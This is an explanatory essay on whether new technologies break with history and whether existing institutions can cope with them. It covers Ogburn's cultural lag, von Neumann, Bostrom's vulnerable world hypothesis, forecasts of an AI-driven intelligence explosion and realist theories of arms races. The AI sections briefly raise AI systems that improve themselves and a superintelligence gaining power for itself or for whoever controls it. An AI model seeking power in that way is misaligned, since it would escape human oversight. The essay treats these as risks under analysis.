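# Continuity and Discontinuity in Historical Change: Can Existing Institutions Handle Unprecedented Technology?

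## What counts as a break in history and what counts as coping with it

In descriptions of how societies change, continuity is the persistence of an earlier pattern through an upheaval, whether or not the pattern is a good one. A discontinuity, or break, is a change after which the earlier pattern no longer predicts what happens. Historians have long argued in these terms about revolutions, and economists about growth. Writers on technology now do the same about nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). The argument matters in practice because the courts, regulators and treaties that people rely on took shape under older technologies, and nobody can be sure in advance that they will manage a new one.

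The Industrial Revolution, Britain's shift from farms and workshops to coal, steam and factories, can look like gradual change or a break, depending on the timescale. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity, roughly the output obtained from given amounts of land, labour and equipment, grew by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860, up from 2% a decade over the two centuries to 1800. A weaver or a member of Parliament would not have noticed growth of half a percent a year. Adam Smith, writing in 1776, expected incomes to rise at a moderate pace and did not foresee a transformation. Over ten thousand years, however, it is hard to find a larger break in the record, because living standards rose slowly, if at all, through almost the whole farming era and then rose very steeply within a few generations.

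Historians also disagree about the term "industrial revolution". The economic historian Rondo Cameron, in *La révolution industrielle manquée* (online 2016), called it a misnomer without scientific basis. According to the Open University, a model of sudden change fits the district around Manchester but not Birmingham, where industry was older. So anyone who calls a technology a break with history has to say which pattern broke, where, and over what period.

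### Four claims under one word

Writers who speak of a break often conflate four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: that a measured trend jumped, that a growth rate changed, that the rules of social and political competition changed, and that the outcome had no precedent.

A jump is the easiest to measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases meant to inform forecasts about AI, measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. By this method, with Royal Navy battleships used as a proxy for ships in general, the *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's giant steamship of the 1850s, came about 400 years early. Nobody launched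 a bigger ship for some forty years afterwards, so the jump did not lead to faster growth. The size of the jump also depends on the curve that the analyst fits to the earlier ships. The figure of 400 years assumes exponential growth, a constant percentage each year. If the growth rate was rising, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

A growth rate can change without a jump and without new political rules. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England before 1600 and slow, steady growth after it. Growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and which many scholars have credited with starting modern growth. Political rules can also change without a visible effect on the growth rate, which the same study estimates at 2% a decade for the whole period from 1600 to 1800. An average over two centuries could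 hide a modest shift, and the economists allow that the political changes may have mattered for later growth.

Gradual progress can lead to unprecedented outcomes. AI Impacts found that between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Over that period, programs steadily improved from weaker than the best human players to far stronger, which had never happened before.

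Whether a single invention counts as a break can also depend on the measure used. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts found that they were not clearly an improvement in energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. Neither measure can show whether nuclear weapons changed how states compete.

*Discontinuism and Its Discontents* (Hewson, 2019) describes how readily such claims are combined in macrohistory, the study of very long-run change. Strong discontinuism, as Hewson calls it, treats the main features of the modern world as recent, shallow-rooted, sudden in origin, born of a great transformation, sharply divided from earlier ages and probably temporary. Marx's account of capitalism has all of these traits. Hewson contrasts this with a moderate version, in which new features grow on old foundations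 and tend to last. On this view, capitalism did arrive, but parts of it are older than Marx allowed and it has proved more durable than he expected. The difference matters for institutions because, if the modern order has deep roots, a new machine may transform production and leave much of that order in place.

### Speed without a jump

A forecast can be alarming without predicting a discontinuity. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Critics had objected that AI research would probably be automated gradually, with no single discontinuous moment. The forecasters agreed, replying that their model has no discontinuities, only exponential and faster-than-exponential curves. They quoted a comparison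 with the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it."

The wider debate has also shifted from asking whether AI progress will be fast or slow to asking whether it will be continuous, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a weaker AI capable of producing, say, 50% economic growth to come before any AI capable of producing 100%. Christiano thinks the gap between them will probably last years, but his definition of continuous progress requires only that the intermediate stage exist, however briefly.

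For a legislature, how long the stage lasts matters more than whether it occurs. If a law takes five years to draft and pass, a quantity that doubles every five years will have doubled once in that time, while one that doubles every six months will have grown 1,024-fold without departing from its trend. By contrast, the *Great Eastern* was a ship centuries ahead of trend, but it gave lawmakers little reason to hurry.

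Extrapolating from smooth curves has misled people before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recall that the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are likewise largely about the right time frame and the assumed trajectory of technology, and only secondarily about the machines. This argument is persuasive for predictions decades ahead, but less so for nearer questions that measurement can help answer, such as whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

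### Cultural lag

An institution is a durable set of rules, or a body that makes and enforces them, such as a court, a regulator, a treaty, a market or a profession. In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn introduced the term still used for the trouble that new technology causes institutions, "cultural lag". Marx and the economist Thorstein Veblen had already described institutions falling behind changes in material life, and Ogburn set out to measure the delay in years. He separated material culture, meaning factories, machines and goods, from the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to it. The machines usually change first, and society goes through a period of maladjustment until the laws catch up. In this scheme, new institutions are "social inventions" made in response to mechanical ones, according to the Society for the History of Technology's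 *William Fielding Ogburn*.

Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer was at fault. This worked tolerably well while tools were simple, accidents were few and employers were nearby. Then machinery spread, and judges gave employers three defences: that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. In New York in the first decade of the twentieth century, insurers paid out on about one in eight reported injuries. Workmen's compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with a fixed payment based on the injury. No state had a general law of this kind in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by January 1922.

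Ogburn judged that the country needed such laws sometime between 1850 and 1870 and broadly had them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. At the accident rates of the 1910s, about 300,000 men would have died at work between 1870 and 1910.

The starting date is the weak point in Ogburn's measure of the lag, because he had no early accident statistics and inferred the need for compensation laws from the growth of railways, coal, iron and industrial employment. The length of the lag therefore depends partly on a judgement about when people ought to have acted. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that the concept stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s although critics had soundly attacked its subjectivity. Ogburn's own figures raise another difficulty, since Germany and Austria passed compensation acts in the 1880s, a generation before most American states,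 while American courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Machinery created the problem in both Europe and America, but politics and constitutional law strongly affected how long it lasted.

### What "handling it" can mean

To say that existing institutions can handle a technology usually means that present bodies, used as they are or reformed by their own procedures, keep the harm within recoverable limits. The phrase settles little until the speaker says how much change it allows. The possible responses form a ladder:

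1. People use the institution unchanged, as injured workers did when they sued for negligence.
2. Judges or officials reinterpret the existing rules. In the accident cases they at first made things worse for the injured, by creating the employers' defences.
3. The institution reforms its rules by normal procedure, as state legislatures did when they passed compensation laws.
4. Existing states create a new body. Governments did this in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.
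5. A different order replaces the old one. Ogburn thought it conceivable that lags would pile up until people changed them wholesale, and used the word revolution for that.

American institutions passed the accident test only after reforms, which came late and after a great many deaths. A new international agency is harder to classify. States create it with treaty powers they already have, which looks like success for the existing order, but they would not need it if the earlier bodies had been enough. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether institutions coped, depending on whether they count only the old rules or also a new treaty.

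### Four positions

Whether a technology is a break in history and whether existing institutions can cope with it are separate questions, and people hold every combination of answers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that history contains abrupt shifts in growth and risk, such as the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, but finds that societies eventually made them governable.

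| Is it a break? | Can institutions cope? | Holder | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Narayanan and Kapoor, for the Knight First Amendment Institute | Safety rules and slow adoption leave time to adjust |
| Yes | Yes, with new norms and bodies | Makrehchi, on past technologies | New institutional frameworks absorbed earlier breaks |
| Yes, in the speed of progress | No | AI Futures Project | AI improves itself inside lightly regulated laboratories and then helps to overcome outside obstacles |
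| No | No, or less and less | Ogburn | Laws commonly trail machines, and the lags accumulate as invention speeds up |

The placings are approximate. Makrehchi is confident about the past but warns that AI may carry extreme risks of a different order, and proposes five tests for a change of regime. Two of these test coping, since they depend on whether oversight reduces harm and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years. If successful coping counts as evidence of continuity, a break that institutions manage well is impossible by definition, and whether a break has occurred is no longer a separate question from whether institutions can cope.

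Narayanan and Kapoor have become harder to classify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to need serious reform, but they expect the effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They reject the belief that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will remove institutional obstacles. They also reject treating existing professions and procedures as fixed and requiring technology to conform to them, which amounts to accepting only the bottom rung of the ladder.

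A person can believe in continuity and still expect disaster, though the belief is easily mistaken for optimism. War is among the most persistent patterns in history, and one of its sources is zero-sum competition, in which one side's gain is another's loss, as with rank, territory or a fixed stock of a resource. Only one state can be the strongest, even if a new technology makes every state richer. Someone who expects this rivalry to return with each new technology may be pessimistic because the motives stay the same while the weapons become more destructive. A break may be welcome, as when the Industrial Revolution removed the limits on growth that had kept most people poor.

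## The view that a new technology can break with history

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Henry Adams estimated that the world's coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and that each ton yielded three or four times as much power by the end of that period. He made a rough check against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. On the principle that "theory may assume what it likes", he assumed the rates for the years before about 1820, for which he had no data series.

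Adams worried more about human minds than about engines. He thought few efforts had been more foolish than the attempt by Americans of 1800 to educate the Americans of 1900, and that a teacher in 1900 had even less to offer the American of 2000, who would command unlimited power. The human mind had adjusted to each new force for five or ten thousand years, and Adams saw no proof that it would now fail, "but it would need to jump." In his argument, the old pattern of gradual human adjustment cannot last because power keeps doubling exactly as before. Later writers kept that structure. The weak part of Adams's version is his law of mind. He chose its formula because it was simple, and admitted that any other would do as well.

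### A world too small for its machines

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine commissioned a series of essays on America in 1980. Most were hopeful, according to The Free Press. The exception was *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) by John von Neumann, a mathematician, computer pioneer and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

People react, decide and form habits at roughly the speed they always did. So when the Industrial Revolution brought faster transport and communication, von Neumann argued, people mostly used them to carry out larger operations over a larger area in the same time, rather than to finish the same operations sooner. Political and economic units grew to match. This growth was also a safety factor, because an expanding world had room to absorb the tensions that technology produced, but by the middle of the twentieth century that room was running out.

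The effect appeared first in war. Von Neumann judged that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to serve as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Aircraft and nuclear weapons then made Russia vulnerable too. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been under the weapons of 1900. He expected climate control to go further. Within a few decades, governments might melt ice fields or alter rainfall for about the cost of building a railway system, and a measure in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries. These technologies would act on the whole planet, far beyond the territory of any one state.

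Von Neumann rejected a ban on the most dangerous inventions. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to keep them apart for long, and that even military secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. A ban would also have to bind every country, and a world that could create an authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved its international problems.

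Von Neumann hoped that states would give up war but doubted they would, because the revulsion against war after 1918 had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. His more modest remedy was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with new political forms that he did not try to design. He thought the human species had faced similar tests before and had come through "after varying amounts of trouble". His essay, a classic statement of a break with history, therefore relies on a long-standing human ability to cope. Several of its forecasts failed, including free energy and government control of the climate. Its account of the mismatch between planetary effects and national governments has held up better. Von Neumann had already noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

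### Learning by accident

Von Neumann also feared that small advances in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. That fear is one case of a more general argument, which most later versions of the view share:

1. Societies learn to govern a technology by surviving its accidents.
2. Some technologies do harm too fast, too widely or too irreversibly for anyone to learn that way.
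3. For those technologies, the methods that worked before will fail.

Plenty of history supports the claim that people learn from accidents. American states replaced the negligence lawsuit with workmen's compensation only after decades of deaths at work. But people also learn by calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, then working on the atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this.

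Calculations can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb would add nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts both episodes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

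Irreversibility hinders learning much more than speed or reach does, because a civilisation that does not survive its first serious accident cannot learn from it. An accident that kills a hundred people in a second still leaves time for an inquiry. Governments can also manage worldwide harm, as they did when they phased out chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol. The clearest examples of irreversible harm are hypothetical, however. Bostrom finds no case of a human civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, though European ships and weapons came close to being such a disaster for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

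Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that no smaller failure gives warning and that nobody acts on a forecast. The Cold War offers evidence for and against this assumption. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had each built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Many strategists think this made a first strike much less tempting, and neither country had to go through a nuclear war to learn it. Yet both governments accepted the possibility of annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. It is therefore safer to conclude only that societies cannot rely on trial and error to manage a technology whose first large error is final, and that the alternatives, foresight and agreement, have so far worked only in part.

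### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one more through luck than care.

He illustrates the luck with an alternative history of physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead have made one from glass, a metal object and a battery. The US government might have closed every physics department in the country, but scientists abroad would have discovered the same method, and no police force could have collected all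 the world's glass and batteries in time.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

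- States cannot watch and stop individuals reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned acts virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

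Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "easy nukes" | A few malicious people can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make at home | Preventive policing in every country |
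| 2a: "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain strong reasons to use destructive weapons | Nuclear forces that cannot survive a surprise attack | Global governance |
| 2b: "worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance, with penalties for polluters |
| 0: "surprising strangelets" | A technology that everyone judges worthwhile has a hidden, catastrophic flaw | A physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

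Bostrom argues that present institutions would not suffice if mass destruction became easy, because criminal law depends heavily on deterrence. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people, and if each could destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would come too late. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or ten thousand, and halving the group helps only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one.

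When the danger comes from ordinary incentives, a state that controls its own citizens perfectly still has to deal with other states. Appeals to conscience are also weak. Bostrom imagines an act that benefits whoever does it but ruins civilisation if half of humanity does it, and guesses that a gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt that many people. If people became twice as resistant, so that it took a gain of 2% to tempt half of them, this would avert disaster only if the act's gain was between 1% and 2%.

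Bostrom doubts that institutions would have time to reform themselves once a danger became clear, because treaties can take decades to negotiate, while a newly published laboratory result might leave only hours or days to respond.

### Policing, world government and their dangers

A general defence would therefore require policing that can intercept almost any preparation for mass destruction and global governance that can bind states even on matters of security. No institution now has either capacity. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system belongs near the top of the ladder of institutional responses, where a different order replaces the old one.

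The main objection is that such a system could make tyranny permanent. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would remain to show a better way. Bostrom concedes this and offers no overall verdict. The concession weakens his case more than it first appears, because he counts institutional designs and ideologies among the technologies that might turn out to be black balls, and a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow is a good candidate. The argument from accidents also applies to the remedy, because humanity might get only one attempt at it.

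The remedy might also increase the danger it addresses. Harsh surveillance could radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom himself observes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations, so better control at home may worsen conflict abroad. Von Neumann's point about bans also applies, because states that could agree on such a strong authority would have little need of it. Nobody has shown how rival governments that now mistrust each other would reach that agreement.

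Smaller steps avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests requiring background checks in certain laboratories and allowing only a few closely monitored companies to synthesise DNA. He would also have funders and researchers slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which implies that an invention's danger, unlike the colour of a ball, can change. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) similarly argues that the threat from missiles depends partly on whether an effective shield comes before or after them. Existing regulators and research bodies could do much of what Bostrom suggests here. But these steps would cover only particular dangers, and Bostrom argues for stronger measures because nobody knows which danger will come next.

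### A century of change in a decade

Artificial intelligence matters to this argument mainly because it could speed up change. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to a remark attributed to von Neumann, that ever-faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea, declaring in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable and that the technical route to it was unimportant, though nobody could yet predict it. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge named three mechanisms: accelerating technology, an "intelligence explosion" and competition, since people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines. A prediction that doesn't depend on the technical route is hard to test, and Vinge's version is now mainly of historical interest.

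In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could make research effort grow much faster than it does now. Human research effort in science and technology grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that efficiency gains let each unit of it do about ten times as much work each year. Together these rates would enlarge the AI workforce 25-fold a year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all humans together, the total grows at something like the AI rate. They consider this parity fairly likely within a decade or two, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

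More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and people working side by side get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, research effort rises about fivefold a year after parity, or ten-million-fold over the decade.

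The argument is weakest on experiments, because extra thinking cannot make a patient respond to a drug sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and they raise the required effort tenfold to allow for delays. The tenfold figure is an assumption, since they have no measurement of how far thought can replace laboratory work. They add that average progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided that mathematics and computing advanced enough. The arithmetic is correct, but such an average is a weaker guide to the strain on institutions, because a century of progress in mathematics would make different, and probably lighter, demands on governments than a century of progress in weapons.

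To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires dissolve, thirty new states write constitutions within a year, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and far riskier course.

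If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same history would take less time. But human conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. A four-year term of office would contain forty years of invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case, in which a century of change happens at the ordinary pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Von Neumann thought that human reaction times kept most processes from getting shorter, so faster machines spread change over a wider area. When AI does the research, human reaction times no longer set the pace of invention, but they still limit how fast people can respond to it.

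Officials could also use AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but think human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions. They want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using AI and to start early on rules for property in space and the rights of digital beings. They also propose spreading data centres across democratic countries so that nobody can monopolise the technology. Existing institutions could make all of these reforms in advance if they chose to.

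The gap between machine and human speed would narrow if people gave up some decisions. Forethought, the nonprofit that published the 2025 paper, lists in *Follow our research* a podcast episode from September 2026 on whether to hand the most important decisions to AI, and one from July in which MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss whether large donors should save for the intelligence explosion. In its short position statement, *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Forethought now says AI is already accelerating innovation and may soon be as capable as human scientists.

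### No sudden jump and no hostile machines

Like the AI Futures Project's faster forecast, this argument does not require a discontinuity in the rate of invention. It also does not require AI that improves itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that such a feedback loop would drive accelerating progress, and their conservative scenario excludes it. The break with history in this argument is that institutions would no longer have decades to respond to each major invention.

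The machines need not be hostile either. Applying von Neumann's reasoning to AI, Nielsen concludes that the basic issue is how much power a system gives its user or itself. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a dictator or a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that keeping AI under control would not solve everything. Governments would still face new bioweapons, and whoever controlled the AI might seize power.

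The view depends on the pace of change. Nielsen thinks people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems science and technology have created so far. If superintelligence were not on the horizon, Nielsen would probably leave the wider danger to future generations.

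## The view that rivalry between states returns with each technology

Von Neumann doubted that states would give up war, however dangerous their weapons became. Political realists, who explain international affairs mainly by power and insecurity, extend that doubt into a general claim about continuity. They accept that a new technology may change how states fight and which state leads. They think the rules of competition stay the same because no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. In *War and Change in World Politics*, the American political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981) argued that the fundamental nature of international relations has not changed over the millennia. Some states always gain power faster than others, and those that gain it try to alter the existing order until the burdens of further change would outweigh the benefits.

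### Sparta, Athens and sea power

Realists trace the claim to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War (432 B.C.)* describes a debate at Sparta the year before. Athenian envoys say that "fear, honor, and self-interest" keep them from giving up their empire, and that others in their place would do the same. Sparta's Corinthian allies warn that improvements always prevail in politics, as they do in the arts, and that Spartan habits are old-fashioned compared with those of Athens.

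Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, bases a theory on the war between Sparta and Athens. Sparta led the Greek cities while power rested on farming and land armies. Then shipbuilding, city walls and money from trade shifted the advantage towards Athens. Sparta could not easily make the same changes, because its farms depended on enslaved labourers, the helots, and its leaders feared that outside influences would lead the helots to revolt. The Spartans came to believe that Athens would keep gaining on them and that they had better fight while they still had an advantage. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, in which case a mistaken belief helped to start the war.

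Gilpin finds the same sequence in the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. The leading state's position erodes, its rivals and allies gather into two blocs, and a small crisis sets off a war that decides who will lead next. Each war came amid changes in how states fought: the spread of mobile artillery and professional infantry in the seventeenth century, mass conscription under the French Revolution and Napoleon, and industrial production by 1914. Technology matters a great deal in this theory because it redistributes power. According to Gilpin, Thucydides thought technology would never change the passions that drive people to use that power, and would only make their wars larger.

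### Anarchy, fear and relative gains

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist of the late twentieth century, tried to explain rivalry between states without relying on human nature or particular leaders. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) recalls that the earlier realist Hans Morgenthau liked to quote Pascal's remark that world history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, and to ask how anyone could make a system out of that. Waltz started from anarchy, which in this literature means that no government has authority over states, whether or not there is disorder.

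A state under attack has no police to call, so it has to rely on its own strength or on allies who may not come. Its officials can count a neighbour's warships but cannot be sure what the neighbour intends, and a friendly government may fall next year. Ships that protect one coast can also attack another, so when one state builds them, its neighbours feel less safe and build their own. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Because a state's safety depends on its strength relative to others, a government may refuse a bargain that would make it richer if its rival would gain more.

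MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* points out that the reasoning resembles that of Thomas Hobbes, who also began with people who care about their own survival and are unsure of others' motives. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign whom everyone obeys, but states have no sovereign above them.

Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz thought that states mainly seek enough power to be safe, since a state that grows too strong frightens others into allying against it. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argued that great powers try to gain as much power as they can because no government can know how much it will need in the future. Arms agreements are easier to explain with Waltz's view.

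A simple game with invented numbers shows how a technology can make two states richer and still start an arms race. States A and B each earn 100 a year, and a new technology raises this to 150. Either can spend 20 on weapons that use the technology. If only one arms, it can extort 40 from the other.

| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | A 150, B 150 | A 110, B 170 |
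| **A arms** | A 170, B 110 | A 130, B 130 |

Whatever B does, A ends up 20 better off by arming, and B faces the same choice. Both arm and finish with 130. That is more than the 100 they had before the invention, but less than the 150 they could have kept.

Rivalry can arise even if neither state is greedy. Suppose A would never extort anything. It gets 130 for sure if it arms. If it stays unarmed, it gets 150 if B is also unarmed and 110 if B is armed and hostile. A therefore does better to arm whenever it thinks the chance that B is armed and hostile is above one half. B then sees A's weapons without knowing why A armed, and raises its own estimate of the danger.

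Concern about relative gains can also stop two states from making a deal that benefits both. Suppose that closer trade would raise B's income from 150 to 160 and A's to 180. A could then spend 20 more than B on weapons and still have as much left for everything else. If B's government fears A, it may turn the deal down.

The two states can restrain themselves if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose they agree not to arm, and each will arm permanently if the other cheats. A state that cheats gains 20 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year. Neither gains by cheating as long as the relationship has at least a 50% chance of lasting from each year to the next. If a state can hide its weapons for two years, that chance must be at least about 71%. Anarchy is the same in both cases, so whether rivals race to build a weapon may depend on how easily they can detect it.

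Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) distinguished changes in the international system from changes of the system, and held that only changes of the system would make the old thinking obsolete. Waltz counted new forms of transport, communications and weapons as changes in the system. Even nuclear weapons, which he called the greatest such change in modern history and perhaps in all history, left each state to look after itself.

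### The dreadnought race

At the end of the nineteenth century, Britain had the world's largest navy and aimed to keep it at least as large as the next two combined. By 1900 it imported 58% of the calories its people ate, so a lost war at sea could have meant hunger. Germany had Europe's largest army, and under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz set out to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He reasoned that a fleet able to inflict heavy losses in a war, even if it could not conquer Britain, would force the British to treat Germany as an equal world power.

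Britain then changed the race by commissioning HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, while an ordinary battleship could fire four. Its turbines drove it at almost 21 knots for long periods, while older ships typically managed 15 to 18. According to *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the ship made all other battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Critics have accused Admiral John Fisher, who led the project, of throwing away a large lead. But Fisher's colleagues knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning similar ships. If Britain had waited, another country would probably have made its fleet obsolete.

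Germany's law of 1906 adopted the new type of battleship and provided for three large ships a year, which Germany raised in 1908 to four a year for four years. Until then British planners had worried at least as much about France and Russia, as 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) explains. In 1909 Germans expected a sudden British attack, and the British suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its law allowed. One report of an extra German battleship arose because a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers.

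The British Liberal government had wanted to spend on social programmes. Under pressure from the opposition, the press and the public, it ordered four dreadnoughts, with four more to follow if needed. Its budget raised taxes to pay for both ships and welfare. The House of Lords rejected it, causing a constitutional crisis that lasted until the Lords gave way after an election. Germany found money harder to raise. Its 1906 law had increased naval spending by about 35% over the previous programme, the national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the German parliament resisted new taxes.

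When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (a faster, more lightly armoured type) and Germany had 17. Including ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26. On either count Germany had about 58% of the British number, short of its target of two-thirds. Dreadnoughts cost £2 million to £3 million each, so Britain had spent roughly £58 million to £87 million on its completed ships and Germany £34 million to £51 million.

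The naval race between Britain and Germany was largely over before the First World War. In 1912 the German chancellor offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain would promise to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain already had that superiority and saw little to gain. Tirpitz had enough influence in Germany to block a compromise, but as Russia expanded its forces, Germany moved money back to its army. 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914. The race did leave the two countries deeply suspicious of each other, and losing it added to German leaders' panic about their country's place in the world.

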